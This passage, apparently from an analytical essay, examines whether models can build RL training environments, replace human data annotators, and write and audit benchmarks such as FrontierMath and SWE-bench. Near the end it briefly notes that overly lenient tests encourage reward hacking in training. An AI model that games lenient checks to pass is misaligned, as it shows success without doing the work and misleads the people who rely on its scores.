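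The model must also pass a usable task sometimes and fail it sometimes, because the training method compares attempts with one another. In a common version, the model attempts each task 64 times and the algorithm compares each score with the average of the 64. If two attempts succeed, the average is about 0.03, so each success is 0.97 above average and each failure is 0.03 below. The model learns to do more of what the two successes did. Zhang measures how much the model can learn from a task by the variance of its score, which is *p*(1 − *p*) when the model passes a fraction *p* of the time.

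| Pass rate | Chance that 64 attempts include both a success and a failure | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.01 |
| 3% | 86% | 0.03 |
| 30% | nearly 100% | 0.21 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 0.25 |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. Judged by the variance in pass/fail results, a model learns as much from a task at 70% as from one at 30%, but pass rates rise during training, so the task at 30% will stay useful for longer. Some tasks that start at 0% become learnable later. Others are impossible, and builders can only confirm that a task is possible by having someone solve it without seeing the answer.

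The difficulty of task that a model can learn from rises as it improves, so old tasks stop being useful. A company therefore needs a continuing supply of new ones, and faster progress would use up the supply faster.

### Prices and quality control

In early 2026, Barber and Denain asked people in the industry about task prices on behalf of Epoch AI. Most said a single task cost $200 to $2,000, though a few very complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack cost about $300,000. Exclusive access to a task cost four or five times as much as access shared with other laboratories.

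Much of this work looks easy to automate. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes copying websites as rote software engineering, which AI companies outsource because it is slow. But one laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that "everyone" has AI throw together buggy copies, and that this has produced many useless environments.

The same interviews suggest that the main limit is quality control. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard. A researcher at a newer laboratory worried that contractors might be secretly using language models to do the work.

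Many of the interviewees sell environments and benefit if buyers believe that good ones are rare and expensive. The complaints about quality are more credible than the prices, because buyers make them too. Auriel Wright, who works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, lists large laboratories' frustrations with their suppliers in the introduction to *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (Wright, 2026). One complaint is that suppliers don't read the transcripts of models attempting their tasks, and another is that they don't employ subject experts. Wright adds that a broken harness makes the model worse.

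### The compute behind each task

Mechanize, the startup whose environments Reed cites, argues that cheap tasks are a false economy. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate what a company spends on computing when it trains on one task:

1. One attempt produces 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, that is $7.50.
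2. The model makes 64 attempts, which cost $480.
3. The company uses the task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

The estimated cost of training with a task depends heavily on the length of each attempt. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues were seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which gives $480 per task. Their figure of $2,400 uses 500,000 tokens, assuming that attempts would keep getting five times longer each year. They argue that companies need both good tasks and plenty of compute, so it makes little sense to spend $100 on a task and then $2,400 on training with it. They predicted that within about a year companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task, turn away from computer-generated tasks, and rely on experts who spend months on the work. Mechanize sells tasks of that kind, and the article ends with a job advertisement.

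Ryan Greenblatt thinks Mechanize is right about the direction but overstates average spending per environment by a factor of ten or more. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Greenblatt, 2025), he puts the compute for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts, 64 in each of five runs, fall within that range, so the two sides disagree about the price per attempt. Greenblatt says that companies train on many smaller tasks, and that the price charged to customers may be three times what the computing costs. He also expects companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the compute to train with them, because it is easier to buy more chips than more good environments. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog thought his range was too low by a factor of ten to a hundred.

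A later example falls between the two estimates. Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks for AI companies. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes training an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute. That is about $280 per task for one run, compared with Mechanize's $480. The model's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At the $2,000 Foody quotes for a legal task, the data would have cost $3.6 million, seven times as much as the compute. Whole companies probably spend more on compute than on data. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while forecasts put OpenAI's research compute for 2026 at about $19 billion.

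Mechanize's arithmetic shows that training on a bad task is expensive, but not that a task written cheaply is bad. The estimate is a reason to check tasks before training on them, but checking also uses compute. Suppose an automated laboratory tests each new task with 20 attempts, which cost $150 at Mechanize's price, and discards half of the tasks. Testing then costs $300 for each task kept, more than half the cost of one training run on it. Discarding half is realistic, since Zhang reports that the builders of Endless Terminals, a set of command-line tasks, had a strong model attempt each task 16 times and discarded about half because no attempt succeeded. Automated researchers could write tasks for almost nothing, but on a fixed stock of chips the testing would compete with training and experiments.

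### Environments that models have built

A model can write a reliable check for a task it can't solve if it starts from the answer. SWE-smith, a system in Zhang's survey, takes a working software project and changes the code until a passing test fails. The task is to fix the code, and the failing test becomes the check. SWE-smith can make hundreds of tasks from one project this way.

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the building of environments for agents that handle email, calendars and similar services. A user asks for, say, ten email tasks of medium difficulty. A model breaks the request into the actions, objects and constraints that the tasks must include, then writes the instructions, data and scoring rules for a simulated service. A validator checks that every item in the request appears in the task and that the rules don't contradict each other. If a check fails,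 the system tries again, up to three times. This produced 1,040 environments for about $80, or 8 cents each. A set of 104 took 1.8 hours, compared with an estimated 208 hours for a person.

Li and colleagues also say that their method is 13,800 times cheaper than human work, but at two hours per task that would mean paying a person more than $500 an hour. The evidence on quality is thin. A model judged the generated tasks to be slightly clearer and more coherent than a human-written set, but it couldn't see the human set's scoring code. The system uses a single model call to decide whether a task can be solved. A judging model can supply up to 55% of a task's score, so some scores could depend mostly on that model's rating. The team used the environments to compare agents, which doesn't show whether a model would learn from them.

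Automation can also speed up existing environments. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent rewrite slow game simulators so that thousands of games could run at once. The cost ranged from 5 cents for Pong to about $6 for a Pokémon battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code, though they extrapolated the $6 from part of the program. Training on the new Pokémon simulator ran about 22,000 times as fast, mainly because the simulator runs on a GPU. Engineers have usually needed months for such rewrites.

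The new version is easy to check because the original program gives the right answer for any situation. The agent tested each component separately, then tested components together, then compared whole games move by move. Finally, the researchers trained players in one version and tried them in the other. The component tests were essential for complicated simulators. On a simulated running robot, an agent that could only compare whole runs failed after 42 attempts, because a force with the wrong sign showed up only as a general failure. With tests of each component, the agent succeeded in five attempts.

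For a card game that had no simulator, Karten and colleagues extracted the rules from the web and built one for about $5. The tests caught an early attempt that used the rules of a different card game. People still had to write the prompts and decide what the tests should measure. In the final check, agents trained in the new version of the running-robot simulator averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the original. That gap exceeds the 100-point limit the team had set for calling the two versions equivalent, though they report that all five translations passed.

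The best evidence that a model can learn from environments it built comes from *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, EvoEnv, started with ten small Python programs that generate puzzles. The same model wrote new programs and practised on the puzzles they produced. For example, one puzzle might be to find numbers from the list 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 that add up to 21. The program can choose some of the numbers first and use their sum as the target, which guarantees that the puzzle has a solution. It can then check any proposal by addition, so it would accept both 8 + 13 and 3 + 8 + 10. The model may be able to write such a program even when it often gets the puzzles wrong.

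EvoEnv accepted a program only if it ran reliably, passed three reviews by the same model, and differed enough from earlier programs. The model also had to solve some but not all of eight sample puzzles. In one run of 100 training steps, EvoEnv accepted 840 programs. Training this way raised the average score of an already strong 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 on eight outside tests from 72.4 to 74.8. Training instead on a fixed set of public maths problems lowered the average to 64.8, and training on a fixed set of hand-made environments lowered it to 69.2.

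These results support the idea that tasks become less useful for training over time, and that a model can replace them as it improves. But the gain is small, and about three-fifths of it comes from the three tests that Shi and colleagues ran only once. The programs also stayed close to problems that are easy to check, with more than two-thirds involving number theory.

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) covers a much wider range of subjects. More than 1,000 copies of the open model GLM-5.1 worked for several days with hardly any supervision and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 settings. Each copy invented a setting, such as a day spa, with a database, tools, a task, a reference solution and a verifier. The verifier had to reject the database before the solution ran and accept it afterwards. A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, then attempted the task 20 times, and the system kept the task only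 if the pass rate fell in a target range. The copies made each setting harder in five stages.

Training on 4,417 of GLM-5.1's recorded attempts raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 18.9% to 52.3% on an outside test of calling software tools, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on a harder one. Some of that gain comes from copying a stronger model, which a company that already has the best model can't do. The tasks were also too easy for good models. Even at the hardest stage, GLM-5.1 passed 79% of the attempts, compared with 25% for GPT-5-mini.

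A low pass rate can mean that a task is difficult or that its verifier relies on a debatable interpretation of what the customer wants, and someone has to read the attempts to find out which. In one of the spa tasks, a pregnant customer asks for a soft massage with "nothing intense". The database lists a prenatal massage with medium pressure and a couples massage with light pressure. GLM-5.1 usually booked the prenatal massage, which the verifier marked wrong, and passed only 22% of the time. Prime Intellect treats this as a failure to read the data, which is reasonable, but a receptionist might well have made the same choice. Wright's complaint about suppliers who don't read transcripts applies just as much to automated suppliers.

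### Where no cheap check exists

Automated construction therefore works best where a program can check the answer. That includes much of coding and mathematics, games with fixed rules, and office tasks that end with a change to a database. Even in coding, these checks cover only part of the skill. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better engineering trade-offs, which tests can't reward.

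Foody thinks people are still essential almost everywhere else. He says a model can't reliably write a rubric for its own mistakes. If Anthropic's Fable wrote the rubric for its own training, it might get half the criteria wrong, which is too much noise for training. At Mercor, experts outline a realistic project and models help fill in the messages and files, but people still do most of the work of writing the task and its rubric. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding, training a weaker model on a stronger one's tasks, and computer security, where an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other.

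Foody overstates the case when he says that people are needed "almost definitionally" to measure what a model can't yet do, and his company's revenue depends on that claim being true. EvoEnv is a counterexample, because a model wrote sound checks for puzzles that it often failed to solve. Models may be able to do this for more kinds of task than Foody allows. One of his examples is a legal task that asks for the maximum liability of two companies, given a large set of documents. A model that wrote the documents could plant the facts that determine the answer. Planting facts would not easily give it a way to judge whether a memo is well argued, though, and it might plant facts that no real case would contain. Foody says that buyers mean two things by quality, realism and accurate verifiers, and planted answers help only with the verifiers.

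AI companies publish little about how much of this work they have automated, so the best evidence comes from their suppliers. Foody says that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, about as many as 4,800 full-time workers would, and that growth was speeding up. Some leading laboratories may buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. Barber and Denain heard that laboratories were also building more environments themselves, which Mercor's figures don't include. In mid-2026, companies still found expert time worth paying for on a very large scale. Automation could be increasing even so, because models may be doing more of the work on each task while companies order many more tasks.

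Greenblatt predicted in 2025 that models would take over gradually, starting by helping people build mediocre environments. He guessed that a good new class of environment takes engineers a few days, and that models might do most of that work alone by about 2028. For small simulated databases, an open model needed almost no help by May 2026. For legal or financial work, the division of labour Foody describes still matches Greenblatt's early stage.

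As with demonstrations of long projects, how long the remaining human work takes depends more on the length of the tasks than on their number. Foody says that some of Mercor's tasks take a person up to a month, and that companies now need tasks that would take 100 or even 1,000 hours, because agents have had little training on tasks longer than ten hours. Companies also need tasks that involve working with other people. He estimates that most jobs consist largely of such work, but that only about 1% of evaluations measure it. These are also the tasks whose answers a program is least able to check.

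## Whether models can replace human annotators

Annotators label data, for example by outlining each car in a photograph or noting whether a news story blames the government. Labeling was often the slowest manual part of building a dataset, because a person had to look at every item. Builders also had to write a codebook with rules for unclear cases and pay several people to label the same items so they could catch mistakes. Annotators needed about a minute and a half to outline one object for COCO, a widely used image collection, and at that speed a million outlines take about 25,000 hours.

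If a model labels as well as a person, computing can replace nearly all of the human labour of annotation. But dataset builders need some human labels to find out whether the model is that good.

### From assisted outlines to automatic ones

In 2023 Meta released SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a user points at. Researchers call the outline a mask. The web contains few ready-made masks, so the team used early versions of SAM to help produce training data for later ones. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the annotation work moved from people to the model.

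At first, professional annotators clicked on an object in a web browser, SAM drew a mask, and they corrected it with a brush and eraser. The team retrained the model six times on the new masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. Next, SAM drew the masks it was confident about, and annotators outlined only the objects it had missed. Their time per mask rose back to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder to outline.

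In the last stage, the team generated masks without annotators. They prompted SAM with a grid of 1,024 points on each image, and it produced several masks for a point that could belong to either a part or a whole object. They kept the masks that SAM predicted to be accurate and that hardly changed when they shifted its cut-off, then deleted duplicates.

| Stage | What people did | New masks | Human time per mask |
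|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Clicked on objects and corrected the masks | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 |
| Semi-automatic | Outlined what the model had missed | 5.9 million | 34 seconds |
| Automatic | Checked a small sample | 1.1 billion | Almost none |

Even at 14 seconds each, 1.1 billion masks would have taken people 4.3 million hours, or more than 2,000 working years.

To check the quality, annotators corrected all of the roughly 50,000 masks in 500 random images. The team measured the overlap between each original and its corrected version, meaning the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. For 94% of the masks, the overlap was above 90%, while earlier studies had found 85–91% between two people's masks. This comparison favours SAM, because the annotators started from its masks and probably left alone any that looked acceptable. A model trained only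 on the automatic masks did nearly as well as one trained on all the masks, which is better evidence of their quality.

SAM's masks have no class labels, which made them easier to automate because the model had to find an object's edges but did not have to identify the object.

### Models that check the labels

*SAM 2* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators judged whether automatic masks for video were satisfactory and repaired the ones that weren't. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to find everything in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". To build its dataset, one model proposed phrases for an image and another drew the masks. Models also took over much of the work of checking whether each mask was good and whether the masks covered every matching object.

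People did both checks for the first 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. The team used those decisions to train versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, which then did the checks about as accurately as people or better. This let annotators concentrate on correcting the images that failed. The process produced 52 million high-quality masks, and the team generated another 1.4 billion without human involvement.

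The researchers timed four ways of labelling the same images of food and drink, a subject that the models hadn't trained on:

| Method | Something matches the phrase | Nothing matches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person works from the phrase alone | 236 seconds | 71 seconds | 90 seconds |
| A person starts from the model's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do the checks and the corrections | 207 | 30 | 50 |
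| Models do the checks, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The average assumes that nothing matches in 88.5% of cases, the proportion in the real dataset. Builders include many such cases so that the model learns not to find objects that aren't there. Most of the time saved came from these cases. The other 11.5% account for about 17 of the remaining 23 seconds, so faster checking could save little more time until models also took over the corrections.

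Another experiment suggests that models can replace human annotators, at least for a subject close to familiar ones. The team trained one model on food images that people had checked and corrected, and another on food images labelled only by models. The second model did slightly worse at first but caught up as the amount of data grew. This worked best when the team mixed in high-quality data on other subjects, so the food labels needed no human time only because people had already labelled a great deal of other data. SAM 3 still does badly on aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images without further training. On the team's own benchmark, it scored 62 with the help of the checking models, compared with 73 for people.

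Specialist images need expert reviewers. *SurgSLOT* (2025) presents a method for outlining and tracking objects in surgical video. One annotator outlined 3 instruments a minute by hand and 26 a minute with a model's help, but a senior surgeon still reviewed the masks that went into the training data. Help from a model doesn't always save time. When Carion and colleagues gave annotators automatic masks for video, the time per clip rose from 38 minutes to 54, though the annotators found 9% more objects.

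### Matching people on text

Language models were competing with low-paid annotators by 2023. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the crowd workers cost.

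Careful annotators are a harder test. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about fiscal policy. The three of them, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per study, and 13 models followed the same codebooks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

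α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, they scored 0.61 on average with each other, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the students scored 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

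The models also had trouble with the same texts as the students. On the clearer tasks, when two students agreed about a text, the models matched the third about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, this fell to 66%. Unclear instructions caused part of the trouble. For one study, rewriting the codebook with clearer definitions raised agreement among the students from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that.

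Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to good models. However, their human coders were students who had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss hard cases, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The result shows that models can replace an attentive educated reader, which is enough for many datasets but not for a surgical dataset.

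### How an accurate model can reverse a result

Model labels can match human labels on most items and still lead to the wrong conclusion in the study that uses them. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) replaced human labels with model labels in 37 tasks from published social science studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

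Conclusions based on the best models' labels differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time. GPT-4o's labels produced a difference where the human labels showed none in 26% of cases, missed a real one in 32%, and reversed its direction in 4%. Errors became much more common when the team chose among the 18 models and a few prompt wordings to get a particular result. They could create a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect and reverse 68% of the real effects. They call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one looks significant.

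Much stronger models have come out since, so the 31% is probably too high for current ones. The measure is also harsh, because a small change in the labels can move a borderline result across the threshold of significance. But ambiguous texts, which Nakamura and colleagues blame for most disagreement, can't be the whole explanation. Baumann and colleagues removed the items on which human annotators disagreed, though in many tasks only one person had labelled each item. They also found no link between human agreement on a task and how often the models' labels led to a wrong conclusion.

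The pattern of a model's errors matters more than their number. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older one, with a true effect of 1.0 on their scale.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
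| Misses 3% with the new drug, 30% with the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors made the effect look smaller. The two more accurate annotators distorted the effect more, in opposite directions, because their errors depended on which drug the patient had taken. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns of the same problem with models that are 95% accurate.

Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel the data from two real studies. In a trial of reading lessons, the effect on pupils' essays was 0.44 using human marks and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' marks. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that reports credited officials with good economic news more than they blamed officials for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

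An automated researcher would face this problem whenever it used a model's labels to choose between two training methods. Suppose method A produces correct answers 50% of the time and method B 53%, but B's answers have an unusual style and the grader rejects one in ten of B's correct answers. B appears to score 47.7%, so the researcher chooses A, even though the grader is right on more than 97% of the two methods' answers combined. Labelling more answers with the same grader would make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

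### Tests for replacing an annotator

Researchers have designed statistical tests of whether a model may replace human annotators. For each annotator, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures whether that person's labels or the model's agree better with those of the remaining annotators. It deducts a small margin from the person's score because a model is cheaper. The model wins the comparison if it reliably does at least as well as the person after this deduction, and it may replace the human annotators if it wins against at least half of them.

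This design needs a panel of people who have all labelled the same items, but in many large datasets different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead checks whether agreement within a mixed group of people and models is reliably no worse than within an all-human group, which doesn't require a shared panel. It recommends validating the model on each task separately, so a laboratory that builds datasets for a hundred new skills would need people to label a sample for each one.

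Passing such a test is limited evidence that a model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* can't detect mistakes that the model shares with people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) warns that the earlier test becomes unreliable when agreement among human annotators is low, as it often is in judging translations. Baumann and colleagues found that a model could pass that test and still lead to wrong conclusions.

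### Correcting model labels with gold ones

A builder can also accept that the model makes mistakes and measure them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that combines many model labels with a few gold labels and gives valid margins of error however bad the model is. To estimate an average, the builder does two things:

1. Average the model's labels on a large number of items.
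2. On a small random sample with gold labels, calculate the average of gold label minus model label, and add it to the first average.

Suppose that a builder wants to know what share of 100,000 answers contain a factual mistake. The true share is 30%, and the builder can afford 500 gold labels. Using these alone, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points

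Now suppose that a model labels all the other answers and gets 10% wrong, evenly balanced between missed mistakes and false alarms. On the gold sample, gold minus model is 0 for 90% of the answers, +1 for 5% and −1 for 5%. The variance of this difference is 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the gold labels themselves. The standard error becomes

√(0.10/500 + 0.21/100,000) ≈ 1.42 percentage points

Without the model, the builder would have needed about 1,040 gold labels to do as well. With it, the builder needs about 240 gold labels instead of 500 to keep the original standard error of 2.05 points, so the need for human labels roughly halves. Labelling a million more answers with the model would barely help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the gold sample.

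If the errors are balanced, the model's labels alone would give an almost exact estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 points. But only the gold labels can show whether the errors are balanced. If all the errors were false alarms, the model's labels would give an estimate of 40%, with the same small standard error. The gold sample would show that the model overcounts by about 10 points, and the correction would bring the estimate back to about 30%.

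A better model reduces the need for gold labels much further:

| Model error, evenly balanced | Standard error with 500 gold labels | Gold labels needed to match it without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.01 points | 520 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 1,040 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 2,060 |
| 1% | 0.47 | 9,500 |

The result in the last row is fragile because 500 gold labels would contain only about five of the model's errors. The first row shows that a poor model adds almost nothing. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the builder multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both steps. The estimate stays correct on average for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from gold labels alone. In the 10% example, the best λ is about 0.76, which lowers the standard error to 1.33 points, the same as about 1,180 gold labels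 would give.

In practice, the gain can be smaller. Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections for model labels. Both greatly reduced false findings, in one case to the intended 5%, but led to many more missed effects than uncorrected labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. This is consistent with the theory, because the best weight depends on the model's errors, which builders have to estimate from the same few gold labels. Stronger models should make the corrections more useful.

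Gold labels for one question don't take long to collect. If three people each spend five minutes on each of 500 answers, that is 125 hours of work, which ten annotators could finish in two days. But a standard error of half a point would require about 4,400 gold labels with the 10% model, which would take the same ten people nearly three weeks. Without the model, it would require 8,400.

Builders can also use people's time better by choosing which items they look at. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which several models disagree, since the codebook is often unclear on these. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a little expert input on such cases helped models revise a codebook until it worked better than one experts had written by hand. However, a sample of only the hard cases would make the model look worse than it is. To use those labels in the correction,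 the builder has to choose items with known probabilities and weight them accordingly.

### Where there is no gold label

Some texts have no single correct label, although all of this assumes that one exists and that somebody can supply it. On one of the 14 political science tasks, which asked whether a speech used emotive rhetoric, the three students agreed no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range in such cases. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly qualify and 100 are ambiguous, the share lies between 30% and 40%. More annotators wouldn't narrow that range, though a more precise definition might.

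Questions of taste, such as which of two stories is better, have no correct answer apart from what people think, but a dataset builder can still ask what a particular group thinks on average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can often predict a group's overall opinion more accurately than human annotators, including members of the group. One reason this is possible is that individuals differ from their group. Suppose that one person's rating typically differs from the group average by 1 point, and that a model's prediction is always off by 0.3. The model beats the average of ten randomly chosen members, which is typically off by 0.32, but not the average of twenty, which is typically off by 0.22. But measuring the model's error requires surveying a large part of the group, and doing so again when tastes change.

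The last case is work beyond human skill, which Davidson expects AI to reach during a software intelligence explosion. If no person can tell whether a research plan is good, the difference between the gold and model labels measures how far the model is from people's mistakes. The replacement tests have the same flaw, since a model loses marks for being right where all the annotators are wrong. A program can settle some of these questions, for example by checking a proof. For others, the only trustworthy label is the result of carrying out the plan, so collecting it takes as long as the plan does.

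## Whether models can write and check benchmarks

People write most benchmark answers and often get them wrong. AI reviewers have become good at finding these errors, but the evidence that models can write good benchmarks is weaker and more mixed.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems for Epoch AI, and another mathematician reviewed each one. The writers finished the 300 problems of Tiers 1 to 3 in February 2025 and the 50 harder problems of Tier 4 that June, according to *FrontierMath*, an overview on systems-analysis.ru.

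When reviewers rechecked 35 of the first problems, they found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions, and two whose answers were too easy to guess. Epoch AI still thought errors were rare. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported known errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right, but people had not finished checking them. A month later it released a corrected version and reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that 42% of the problems had contained errors.

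| | Problems before the audit | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The May figure counts the problems the AI review had flagged by then, and the June figure counts the problems Epoch AI changed or dropped. Epoch AI did not explain the increase. The review was still under way in May, so it may have reached more problems afterward, or the people checking the flags may have found errors the AI had missed.

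Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the others, which suggests that errors in the hardest problems are also the hardest to repair. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), called the errors "small but critical" and reported that models scored higher on the new version but kept roughly the same ranking. The flawed benchmark could therefore still show which model was better, but it understated how capable they all were. A perfect model might have scored little more than 58% on it.

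AI review can save experts a lot of time. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. At ten hours each, re-solving all 350 problems would take 3,500 hours. Re-solving only the third that the AI had flagged would take about 1,200 hours, but the experts would miss any errors the AI had missed.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI had tried to prevent such errors in SWE-bench Verified, its 2024 selection of problems from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February.

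At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the benchmark itself probably caused part of the slowdown. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the official solutions or problem descriptions from memory, because developers train on the public projects that the problems come from.

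OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution in training.

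### Where agents and engineers disagreed

The SWE-Bench Pro audit is useful because AI agents and people reviewed the same tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each one several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis.

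| | Agents, with a researcher's final decision | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The agents were more cautious reviewers than the engineers. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers reported more than twice as often. A likely reason is that overly strict tests are easier to notice, because a sensible solution fails and a reviewer can ask why. When a test is too lenient, the reviewer sees only a pass and has to imagine a wrong solution that would also have passed. An automated laboratory would need to worry most about lenient tests, since they also encourage reward hacking in training.

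Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The SWE-bench Verified audit had a similar limitation because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests are common and overly lenient ones are rare.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied the same idea much more widely. One agent collected the files for each task, and another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looked for faults in the instructions, environment and scoring. The second agent found a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor faults in a further 15.1%.

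The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding to 38.4% in professional work, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in AI safety. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to complicated environments and scoring. In safety, for example, about half of the faults were in the scoring, which often depends on a model's judgement or a rubric.

The agent reported some false faults and missed some real ones. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all its findings, the true share of broken tasks would be nearer 19%. But an earlier version of the agent, running on Opus 4.6, found only 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. Missed faults would push the true share back up, so the estimate of about a quarter may be roughly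 right.

The low rate in mathematics is surprising given FrontierMath's 42%. In the main audit, the agent only read each task and its answer, and most of the major faults it found in mathematics were unclear instructions. A reviewer usually has to solve a research-level problem to discover that its official answer is wrong. This probably explains why FrontierMath's errors were found in 2026, when models could solve most of it. If so, AI reviewers can't thoroughly audit a benchmark until about the time it stops being hard for them.

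### Why the hardest questions contain the most errors

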